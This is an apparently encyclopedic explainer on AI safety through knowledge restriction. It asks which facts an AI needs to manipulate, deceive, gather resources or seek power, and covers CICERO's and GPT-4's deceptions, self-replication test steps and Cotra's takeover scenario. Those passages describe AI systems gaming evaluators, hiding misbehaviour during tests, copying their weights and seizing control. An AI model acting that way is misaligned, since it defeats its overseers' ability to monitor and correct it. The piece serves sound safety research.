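# What an AI must know to manipulate, deceive, gather resources or seek power

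## Making an AI safer by leaving out knowledge

Most research on AI safety concerns a system's goals (what it tries to do) and its permissions (what its operators let it do). A smaller body of work concerns what the system knows. An AI that has learned nothing about how people form beliefs should have trouble misleading them, and one that knows nothing about its own testing should have trouble behaving well only during tests. Some researchers have therefore proposed a *domain-restricted system*, an AI that knows one field, such as mathematics or engineering, and as little as possible about anything else. How safe such a system would be depends on what an AI must know to manipulate people, deceive them, gather resources or seek power.

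Today's leading general-purpose models are a long way from this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that their training data come from across the internet. Much of that data is writing by people about people. Developers filter it, partly to remove dangerous knowledge, but what remains still covers psychology, politics, software and AI itself. Leaving out knowledge therefore requires either building systems differently or removing whole parts of the usual data before training (*data filtering*).

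### The case against human models

The usual candidate for exclusion is knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for leaving it out. They use *human models* to mean, roughly, an AI's internal representations of how people think, choose or react. Much safety research deliberately gives a system such models because human values are hard to write down, so researchers have the system learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant object that approval is only a procedure for judging outcomes. People carry it out with limited information and time, and what they approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection.

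Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of developers who ask a very capable AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers are not sure that the AI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on data about a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities. Each time, it returns a sensible-looking plan, supported by arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the developers should run it on the real city and build the result depends a good deal on whether the AI has a model of the people who check the plans. Without such a model, the AI's plans probably look good because they are good, but an AI that has one may produce plans that look good because it knows what reviewers like.

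A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the AI's plans are good and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of good plans among the approved plans is

P(good | approved) = P(approved | good) P(good) / [P(approved | good) P(good) + P(approved | bad) P(bad)].

Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones. The share of approved plans that are good is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the AI gains a human model that lets it make bad plans look better, so that reviewers approve 60 percent of those, the share falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, to argue that the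 more a system's outputs reflect the reviewers' judgement, the less independent an audit by those reviewers becomes. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past exams instead of studying the subject.

Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. When an audit finds a bad plan, the developers debug the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws their audits miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward flaws that audits miss weaker than the pressure when an AI models humans. It acts only when people revise the system, whereas an AI with a human model can fit its plans to the reviewers every time it runs.

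Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument concerns mistakes in construction. Developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so they would like every design close to the intended one to be safe too. Human models make this harder because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Breaking into a secure computer or hiding an activity from overseers is much easier for a system that can infer which loopholes the overseers will miss. Some bugs would also do more damage. If a programmer gets the sign of an objective wrong, the system pursues the opposite of what it should, which is worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns puzzles. The post gives no way to measure how close two designs are, so the argument remains a plausible intuition about engineering, and Kumar and Garrabrant did not intend their arguments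 to be decisive.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a training plan that avoids human models altogether. He called it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Because this plan would allow only listed subjects, rather than excluding one as Kumar and Garrabrant would, it also keeps out topics that nobody thought to ban, such as the AI's own training process.

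Hubinger expects that a model without complex representations of human behaviour could not trick people to nearly the same extent. But he thinks that with ever better training, the best STEM AIs would probably acquire goals that are useful for almost any purpose and that put them at odds with people. The plan's safety therefore depends on the model reasoning only about its permitted subjects. The sandbox does not guarantee this, because a model that considers only permitted problems might solve one of them by building another model that considers forbidden ones.

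Hubinger thinks developers could deal with this by trying to prevent the model from running any optimisation of its own, which he calls mesa-optimisation, or by ensuring that any such optimisation is myopic. Myopic optimisation judges each output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences. He hopes that leaving out models of humans would make either condition easier to enforce, because a model that represents agents such as people is more likely to become agent-like itself. He offers no experiment to support this.

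A STEM AI could still be very valuable, for instance in protein folding or nanotechnology. But it could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger worries that a STEM AI's inventions might make other advanced AIs easier to build without making them any safer.

### Why "leave out humans" is not yet an instruction

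The advice to leave out human models is hard to follow. An AI that plans public transit has to estimate how many passengers will board at eight in the morning and how far they will walk to a station, and those estimates are themselves models of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems difficult even to specify a system for human use without modelling humans. The AI could not plan transit if a developer removed every such estimate. If the developer removed only the psychology textbooks, a capable system could still learn a fair amount about people's habits from the ridership data.

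The reasons for the exclusion also differ, and they call for different exclusions. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that may represent minds only by means of an approved class of simple models. The entry separates five goals that such a restriction might serve:

- to avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations become conscious beings whom the AI could mistreat;
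- to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations;
- to prevent it from manipulating its programmers;
- to avoid creating conscious beings in its other internal processes;
- to make self-improvement somewhat harder for it.

Crude statistics about crowds would not create conscious beings, but they might well help an AI manipulate people. Facts about AI design are relevant to self-improvement but reveal little about human psychology. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human, which Arbital takes to include modelling anything that humans partly affect, such as roads, prices and computer programs.

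A commenter on the entry doubts that the restriction would make the problem much easier. The commenter reasons that if an AI becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some way. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs partly answers this, because they want the restriction for exactly the case in which something has gone wrong and nobody has noticed. But that answer works only if the restriction would stop the trouble, and judging that requires a list of the ways an AI could cause trouble.

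### Prerequisite analysis in four steps

*Prerequisite analysis* starts from such a list and works back to what a system should not know:

1. Name the harmful strategies.
2. List the routes to each. A *route* is one particular way of reaching the harmful end.
3. List the knowledge that each route needs, sorted into *knowledge categories*, groups of related facts that developers could leave out together.
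4. Find the categories that developers must remove so that every route lacks something it needs.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by subverting a person's reasoning; *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. *Deception* is behaviour that regularly leaves others with false beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, adds that the other party must act on the belief in a way that benefits or could benefit the system, and sets aside whether the system intended this. On that definition, an AI that merely gets a fact wrong is not deceiving anyone.

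*Resource gathering* is the acquisition of money, computing power, data or access beyond what the assigned task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which tests AI models in the role of system administrator, defines *power-seeking* as any attempt to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Resource gathering is therefore part of power-seeking, but it is listed separately because an AI may need different facts to divert a computer's processing time than to resist a shutdown.

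The transit planner also illustrates the remaining steps. Suppose the harmful end is that reviewers approve a bad plan because they believe it is good. The AI could write a report that exploits what reviewers tend to overlook, which takes knowledge of human psychology. It could alter the simulation's output files so that waiting times look short, which takes knowledge of the test software. Or it could recognise the made-up cities as tests and plan well for those but badly for the real one, which takes *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of how people train, test and use it. No single category of knowledge is needed for all three routes. If developers removed only human psychology, the AI might reach the same end by one of the other two routes (*substitution*). To close all three, they would have to remove psychology, the test software and situational awareness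 together, even if that made the planner less useful.

### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful knowledge

A knowledge category is *necessary* for a harmful end if every route to that end needs it. A collection of categories is *sufficient* if it makes at least one route possible for a system that also has the required skill and motive. Knowledge is merely *helpful* if it makes a route quicker or more likely to succeed but the system could do without it. Removing necessary knowledge blocks every route. Removing helpful knowledge makes success harder or less likely, which may be worth doing but doesn't guarantee that the system will fail. Kumar and Garrabrant say that manipulation is "much easier" with a good psychological model, and Hubinger says that a STEM AI would be less able to trick people. Both claims are that knowledge of humans is helpful, not that deception is impossible without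 it.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In its 2025 safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, needs both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. If that is right, DeepMind only needs to show that Gemini lacks one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers tested the claim by looking for severe harm that had come about without stealth. They proposed two accidents as examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market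 within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

Knight Capital is the weaker of the two examples because its loss falls well short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the threshold for severe harm. Neither failure was deliberate, so neither shows that a saboteur could do the same without hiding anything. Still, the CrowdStrike failure, which caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, shows that one accepted change can do severe damage under ordinary oversight. The reviewers also checked the sources that DeepMind had cited as expert consensus on situational awareness. They found support, at most, for the weaker view that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

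In any prerequisite analysis, a single route that works without a category of knowledge refutes the claim that the category is necessary, but establishing the claim requires a complete list of routes. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of having one.

### Knowledge, skill and motive

Published lists of what an AI needs to cause harm often include more than facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, says that strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe and want). Goal-directed behaviour is not knowledge, and theory of mind is partly a skill, so deleting a set of facts is not enough to remove either from a model.

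Even situational awareness is only partly knowledge. An example safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides it into knowledge of facts about language models and their deployment, the ability to relate facts to objectives, and the active search for information about current deployment and oversight. These correspond fairly well to knowledge, skill and motive, and data filtering acts directly only on the knowledge. The safety case also includes an objection to its own reasoning, which is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm.

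Models that know how to seek power vary a good deal in their motive to do so. Azarm and colleagues gave seven leading models a total of 2,800 Linux administration tasks and had other language models judge whether they took more access or resources than they needed. After correction against human judgements, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent across the models. The judges detected power-seeking every time the prompts explicitly called for it, so the low rates do not show that the models lacked the knowledge. The models might still behave worse outside the test, although the researchers made the environment resemble real administration work and read the transcripts for signs that a model had recognised an evaluation.

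Because developers cannot yet count on an AI system having good motives, prerequisite analysis assumes that the system has the skill and motive to cause harm. The aim is to identify which missing facts would still stop it. After training, a system with internet access may be able to look up what its developers left out, so the analysis has to cover the system's tools and access as well as its training data.

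## What each of the four strategies requires

Most of the facts behind manipulation, deception, resource gathering and power-seeking fall into five knowledge categories:

- human minds: how people think, choose and react;
- overseers: the bare fact that someone reads the system's outputs and may act on them;
- the system's own situation: that it is an AI, and how people train, test and use it;
- computing systems: software, hardware and networks;
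- economy and institutions: money, contracts, companies and laws.

A system could know about its overseers while knowing very little about human minds, so the two are separate requirements. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that most dogs seem to grasp that they are less likely to get into trouble if they steal food while nobody is looking. A dog can act on that without understanding much about its owner's beliefs.

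### Deception

Researchers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional, and the answer determines whether a deceiver needs a model of other minds. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to hold a belief that the deceiver considers false. A system with that intention must represent both what it takes to be true and what the other party will come to believe, so this definition makes a model of belief a requirement for deception.

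*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) formalizes this idea using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how variables and players' decisions influence one another. Roughly, a player intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, a defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker must decide whether to attack without knowing which. The defender's best policy is to defend in both cases, so that it always looks strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would instead choose the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Under this definition, the defender therefore intends its bluff to prevent the attack.

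Some invented numbers show which facts the bluff depends on. Suppose that 90 percent of defenders are strong, and that the attacker gains 1 point by attacking a weak defender and loses 1 point by attacking a strong one. If every defender defends, the attacker learns nothing from watching them, and an attack is worth on average

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 points.

The attacker stays away. If weak defenders retreated, the attacker would know which ones to attack and would gain a point each time. Bluffing helps a weak defender only because the attacker cannot tell it from a strong one. To bluff for that reason, the defender must know how the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker sees. A defender that defended out of habit would keep defending even if no attack were possible, so it would fail the test for intention.

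The model of the attacker only has to link the defender's moves to the attacker's belief and choice. It need not include emotions or personality. The paper's definitions also refer only to behaviour, so inferring what the player knows from skilled play requires a separate proof.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey with the same main title as the Peking University one, do not require intention. On their definition, a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not causing those beliefs is its goal. One of their examples is imitation. Language models learn to reproduce human text, so they often repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. A model can do this using only the patterns in the text, without knowing what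 its readers believe or even that it has readers. On this definition, a system can deceive without representing what others believe, though doing so helps.

Park and colleagues chose this definition for practical reasons. Whether today's AI systems have beliefs and goals is controversial, but false beliefs can harm people either way. Park and colleagues also argue that their definition works under most views of what a language model is. If a model only plays roles, it can still learn deceptive ones. If it only predicts the next word, researchers can still check whether its predictions leave people with true or false beliefs.

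The choice of definition determines whether developers can say that a system with no human models cannot deceive anyone. On the intention-based definition they can, but the system might still mislead its users every day by repeating falsehoods. Developers who care mainly about what users end up believing should therefore use the broader definition, and accept that removing knowledge of human minds would not rule deception out.

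The formal definition of deception in the Peking University survey *AI Deception* also does not require intention. It requires that the system benefit, and that the other party hold a belief that differs from the system's and respond reasonably to it. A system that had no view about whether a bridge was safe could not deceive anyone about the bridge. The system therefore needs knowledge of the subject, but not of minds. Other passages in the survey describe the belief only as false, and by that wording the system would not need knowledge of the subject either.

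CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy*, fits all of these definitions fairly well. Park and colleagues describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it if anyone entered those waters. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The plan used the game's map and rules, the other players' interests and the fact that players rely on promises. It did not depend on CICERO knowing that it was an AI, or on any facts about computers or the real economy.

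Another of CICERO's lies is harder to classify. Its infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest this may have increased the player's trust. But CICERO may also have been copying the kind of excuse human players give, without any idea of how the player would react. It is impossible to tell from the message alone which explanation is right.

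Knowledge of the system's own situation mattered more in a case involving GPT-4. The model needed to pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out robots, and got a human worker to solve it by pretending to be a visually impaired person. To invent that excuse on purpose, the model had to know that it was not human, that the worker might object to helping a robot, and that poor eyesight would explain the request.

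### Manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe definitions of manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Only intent makes any particular knowledge necessary.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues explain this with causal influence diagrams, in which paths of arrows run from a system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. If a path runs through a person's behaviour, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. In their example, a recommender system repeatedly chooses a post to show, receives a reward and leaves the user slightly changed. If training maximises the sum of rewards over time, the recommender benefits from making the user easier to please later. The diagram describes the training setup but does not show what the recommender knows. The recommender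 might never act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little data.

Covertness and harm depend mostly on the person being influenced. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. A recommender may be covert simply because its users do not understand how it works. Under one definition of harm they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A system's influence could therefore be both covert and harmful without the system knowing that it was either.

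*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as secretly influencing what users believe, feel or decide, to serve a goal they do not know about. A system can do this without knowing that users are unaware of the goal, because the company behind the system may never have disclosed it. A system that does the hiding itself needs more knowledge, since it must know there is someone to hide the goal from.

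Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss Ashton's stricter definition, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result and benefits from it. In manipulation, the result is a change in a person, so the system must foresee how that person will react. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that intent in this sense does not require humanlike reasoning and planning abilities.

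Even then, the system may need to know very little. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that leads users into a long video series. After many hours, users are no longer really interested but keep watching because they have already watched so much. Psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy, but the recommender only needs to predict that people who have watched six episodes will usually watch a seventh. This prediction is a human model in the broad sense, and like the transit planner's knowledge of passengers, it can come from records of behaviour alone.

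Carroll and colleagues see problems both with including intent in a definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Without it, a system that tries actions at random and once happens to do something covert and harmful would count as manipulative. But researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. An AI may also use concepts unlike ours, so that its planning doesn't look like planning to influence a mind even when it has that result. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* says that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

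Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, someone who does not want a friend to board a plane can tell the friend about recent crashes. If every deception is also a manipulation, then any category of knowledge that is necessary for manipulation is also necessary for deception. This argument works only if the two definitions treat intent in the same way.

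Language models can also pick up manipulative habits without planning them. Developers often train these models to produce answers that human raters approve of, and Carroll and colleagues note that the models often sound authoritative even when they are wrong. This may be because a confident tone led raters to approve wrong answers. If so, the models could have learned the tone from the raters' approval without learning why it works.

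Carroll and colleagues describe a safety measure which suggests that "human minds" may be too broad a category for the knowledge manipulation requires. Designers could train a recommender with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of a user's state. The recommender might know a great deal about what users like and still not plan to change those parts, because in its model it cannot. It would lack one causal link, not a whole subject, so a developer could not produce this ignorance just by deleting texts about people.

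### Resource gathering

The most detailed tests of what an AI must do to gather resources come from research on self-replication, in which a system copies itself to computers that its developers do not control. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into parts, so that researchers can test each one without having an AI actually escape. The parts draw on different facts:

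- To obtain resources, the system must know how to rent servers, pay for them and get through identity checks.
- To copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it must know that they exist, where to find them and what protects them.
- To install the copy, it must know what hardware and software the model needs.
- To keep the copy running, it must know how to recover from failures and pay its bills, and it helps to know what would lead someone to shut the copy down.

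All four parts require knowledge of computing systems. The first and last are the main parts that also require knowledge of the economy and institutions. The second is the main part where the system must understand its own situation, because it cannot deliberately copy its weights unless it has some idea of what it is. It hardly needs to understand human minds, except where it has to persuade a person to approve something. In the 2025 tests, models managed many of the separate tasks, such as renting servers, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

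Later results were higher. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rising from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks among the tasks at which systems improved.

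These were simplified tasks in controlled environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

We cannot tell from a success rate which facts a model knew. A model that fails to rent a server may not know how cloud accounts work, or it may know this and lose track of the task halfway through. Success can also depend heavily on things other than knowledge. In another result from the same report, well-designed scaffolds (outside programs that let a model use tools or break a task into steps) raised the average success rate of the best models by almost 40 percent on a public test of software engineering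 in late 2024. The models' training was the same with and without the scaffolds.

The institute came closer to separating facts from skill in a biology test that required models to retrieve DNA sequences from online databases. In the easy version, the researchers gave the models the database keys. In the hard version, the models had to work out which sequences they needed and how to find them. Models with web access can now retrieve sequences even when the instructions do not name them. A similar system that lacked some fact about cloud computing could probably look that up too.

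Self-replication is also only one way to gather resources. A system that already administers a server might start extra processes there, which requires knowledge of computing but not of banks, identity checks or human minds. A system that knew nothing about computing might ask its operator for a bigger budget or persuade the operator to buy more machines. Therefore, none of the five categories is necessary for gathering resources in general, although particular methods do require some of them.

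### Power-seeking

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking so broadly that a system meets the definition if it gives itself administrator rights it has no use for. To do that, it needs to know only how those rights work. Resource gathering falls under the same definition, so any category that is necessary for power-seeking must also be necessary for resource gathering.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith considers a more ambitious kind of power. He worries about systems that combine advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and *strategic awareness*. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their environment. Of the three properties, only this one consists mainly of knowledge, specifically knowledge of consequences.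 A system could know every security flaw in a data centre and still lack strategic awareness if its plans never accounted for what it could do once it controlled the data centre.

Cotra describes in more detail what a system would need to understand. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to automate scientific research. Magma rewards Alex largely for work that human evaluators judge to be good. The company tries to build the most powerful model it can and takes only the most obvious precautions. Cotra argues that if those assumptions hold and the training method scales far enough, an AI takeover is more likely than not. She does not expect events to unfold exactly this way.

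In the first stage of the story, Alex is in the laboratory and finds that its evaluators make systematic mistakes, so it sometimes earns more reward by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. When Magma sets up situations to catch bad behaviour, Alex benefits from estimating how likely it is to be in one. Alex therefore uses facts about human minds, its overseers and its own training. In the second stage, Magma deploys a very large number of copies of Alex, which do research, earn money and improve the computers they run on. As people lose track of what the copies are doing, Alex can eventually take control of its own rewards and stop anyone from taking that control back.

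What Alex would need to know depends on what it wants. If it wants a high number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre, change the number and defend the building, which requires knowledge of computing and physical security. If it wants certain people to enter a high number, it could take them hostage, but it would need to know who they are and what would make them comply. If it wants people to believe it is doing well, it could show them invented logs and bug reports, which requires knowing what real records look like and what the readers would find convincing.

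Cotra calls Alex's understanding of its position *situational awareness*. She describes it as a cluster of skills that includes an agent's ability to tell itself apart from the rest of the world, to understand the outside forces that shaped it, and to understand its position relative to those who may have power over it. These skills come in degrees. Characters in a video game have none of them, mice probably have a few, and schoolchildren can make fairly sophisticated inferences about their teachers. Cotra compares Alex to a college student who knows how a professor's political views affect grading. GPT-3 had some of the relevant facts, including that language models exist and that OpenAI trained it, but could not consistently predict text that described its own design.

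Cotra thinks Alex would learn about its situation from many sources. Evaluators' feedback would show what they look for and what they miss, and they would probably tell Alex outright that it is a machine learning model. Alex would also design and train models much like itself, because Magma wants it to automate AI research. Magma could try to censor this evidence, but Cotra expects that such a capable system would find less obvious clues, and that removing all of them would destroy much of Alex's economic value.

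Cotra's argument is weaker for a domain-restricted system. A system that only proves theorems has no need to read about AI training or talk with its evaluators, so it lacks Alex's richest sources of evidence. Cotra also describes what would be enough for one imagined model under her assumptions, and does not argue that every takeover would need all of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could also lose control because someone deliberately released a highly agentic AI system. A system released this way would not have to understand its overseers to escape them.

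### Where the published lists disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a non-exhaustive table of capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, including agentic capabilities, situational awareness and oversight evasion. Agentic capabilities are skills, such as making plans, delegating tasks and using tools. Situational awareness is partly knowledge, because the table defines it as the ability to access and use information about the system itself, the processes that can modify it and the context of its deployment. A developer could filter out some of that information. Oversight evasion is harmful behaviour that gets around monitoring or disables it, so a developer would have to work out which facts it requires before filtering them out.

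The Peking University survey's list is longer. It groups nine capabilities under perception, planning and performing:

- perception: self-knowledge, world-modelling, theory of mind and situational awareness;
- planning: long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness;
- performing: persuasion and tool use.

Only the perception group comes close to a list of knowledge, and even in that group, theory of mind and world-modelling are largely abilities. Facts about computing or the economy have no entry of their own. They would presumably come under world-modelling, the ability to represent reality and predict what will cause what, but that category is too broad to help a developer decide which documents to remove.

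The list also fits poorly with the survey's own definition of deception, which requires no model of the other party's mind. The survey places theory of mind under perception, and its abstract calls perception, planning and performing essential preconditions. But in the caption of its diagram of these capabilities, the survey claims only that they correlate with deception. Only the weaker wording is accurate under the survey's definition. Theory of mind would make many deceptions easier, but a system could also learn a useful false signal by trial and error.

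The lists also differ on what situational awareness includes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers the system and its surroundings. Cotra also includes the people who have power over the system, and she expects Alex to understand their psychology. The Peking University survey treats it as a combination of self-knowledge, world-modelling and theory of mind, but also lists those three separately. The implications of finding that situational awareness is necessary for some harm would therefore depend on the definition. Under Cotra's broad definition, developers might conclude that they should remove facts about people, even though the harm might depend only on the system knowing that it was in a test.

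Lists of capabilities still help researchers judge how close current systems are to causing harm. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends tracking early signs such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and separates what systems can do from how often and why they do it. According to the paper, the evidence so far relates to particular component capabilities, not to the ability of current systems to cause a full loss of control. To identify what an AI must know, though, researchers must break each capability down further into the facts it uses.

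### The four strategies and the five categories

In the table, *necessary* and *helpful* mean the same as before, though in some cells a category is necessary only for the version of the strategy named there. *Not needed* means that typical cases use the category little or not at all. Where the answer depends on a definition, the cell includes both answers.

| Strategy | Human minds | Overseers | Own situation | Computing systems | Economy and institutions |
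|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Necessary if manipulation requires intent, because the system must foresee how a person will react; otherwise helpful | Helpful: the system can avoid wording that a reviewer would catch | Helpful: the system can exploit the trust that people place in an AI assistant | Not needed: words or recommendations are enough | Not needed, unless the subject is money, law or politics |
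| Deception | Necessary if deception means intending to cause a false belief; helpful if systematically causing false beliefs is enough | Helpful; necessary for deliberately misleading an overseer | Helpful: the system can hide that it is an AI | Helpful: the system can falsify records as well as make false statements | Not needed, unless the lie concerns money, law or politics |
| Resource gathering | Helpful: the system can persuade people to hand over money or access | Helpful: the system can avoid uses that would attract attention | Helpful; necessary for deliberate self-replication, because the system must find its own weights | Helpful; necessary for taking over computers directly | Helpful; necessary for renting servers on the open market |
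| Power-seeking | Helpful on the broad definition; necessary for a plan to control people, because the plan must represent how they will respond | Helpful; necessary for deliberately evading oversight | Helpful; necessary for behaving well only until a takeover can succeed | Helpful: the system can take access it does not need, but it could also gain power through people or money | Helpful: the system can turn money and contracts into lasting control |

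## When acting well proves that an agent knows something

Most of the "necessary" entries in the table above follow from definitions, such as the definition of deception as intentional. Developers would want something stronger, a proof that any system with a certain ability must have certain knowledge, however its designers built it. Such proofs exist, but each covers only agents that meet fairly strict conditions.

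### Recipes and parameters

An agent that wants to pick up a tower of blocks needs a free hand. It also has to know how to pick up towers and which tower to pick up. Planning researchers call these last two requirements *knowledge preconditions*, and Morgenstern described them in 1987. Lochbaum's *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* restates Morgenstern's account formally.

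First, the agent needs a recipe, which is a set of smaller acts and constraints that make up the act. Each smaller act may need its own recipe, and so on down to basic acts that the agent can do directly. Second, the agent must be able to identify the act's parameters, which are the things it involves. What counts as identifying them depends on the purpose. Someone posting a letter to John needs his postal address, but a visitor could find him with "the only yellow house on Cherry Street."

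An AI that copies its own weights would need both a recipe, which is the commands for sending files to another machine, and parameters, which include the location of the weights and the other machine's address. Developers might therefore block the copying by withholding one parameter instead of knowledge of a whole subject, but this works only as long as the AI cannot find the parameter by searching the disk.

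Morgenstern assumes her requirements for performing an act deliberately and does not prove them. Lochbaum replaces knowledge with belief, because an agent can plan with a recipe that turns out to be wrong. An agent typing at random could also, with enormous luck, enter the right commands without a recipe. A proof that knowledge is necessary has to start from what the agent achieves.

### The cash machine

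Moses (2016) proves in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must also know that the condition is true whenever it performs the action. He calls this the *Knowledge of Preconditions principle*.

Moses's example is a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty of money, but today the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank, so it doesn't pay her. The rule doesn't mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid Alice anyway, it would also pay her if her account were empty, because it would have the same information, and that would break the rule. A machine that never breaks the rule can pay only when its information rules out an empty account.

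The general proof has the same form. Moses calls the information that an agent can use to choose its actions its *local state*. Two situations are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the present one. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent performs the action without knowing that the condition is true.
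2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible situation that looks the same to the agent and in which the condition is false.
3. The agent's local state settles whether it acts, so it performs the action in that situation too.
4. The action can therefore happen while the condition is false, which means that the condition was not necessary after all.

Step 3 assumes that the agent's local state completely determines whether it acts, so the theorem as Moses states it doesn't cover an agent that decides by tossing a coin. Moses calls this assumption *conscious action*, but it has nothing to do with consciousness. The more important assumption is that the condition holds every time. If the bank tolerated one bad payment a year, the machine could sometimes pay without knowing the balance.

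Moses's definition of knowledge is also very undemanding, because an outside observer ascribes the knowledge and the agent does not have to compute or represent anything. In his example, a lamp switch in the off position counts as knowing that the lamp is not lit. A jellyfish that never stings its own flesh must know, in this sense, that it is not about to sting itself. Developers could not remove this kind of knowledge by deleting documents, since it may consist only of a sensor that reacts to the right thing.

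What an agent knows in this sense also depends on its surroundings. Moses describes four agents in a row that each start with a number. The first agent must print only the largest number. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first agent knows the answer after receiving one message. But if it cannot rule out a fifth agent, it may not know the answer even after seeing all four numbers.

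By Moses's principle, an AI that must never misbehave during a test must know, each time it misbehaves, that it is not being tested. Developers could take this knowledge away without changing the training data, by building tests that the AI cannot distinguish from real use. The AI would then have to behave well everywhere or misbehave in some of the tests. This comes close to proving that misbehaving only outside tests requires one part of situational awareness, but only for an AI that takes no risk of being caught.

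Moses goes on to show that coordination requires more knowledge. If several agents must act at exactly the same moment or not at all, any condition for acting must be *common knowledge* among them. Each agent must know it, know that the others know it, know that they know that, and so on without end. Copies of an AI that share a reliable clock and a fixed starting time would meet this requirement without reasoning about one another, because Moses's definition of knowledge depends only on the information they have.

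### Agents that are allowed to fail

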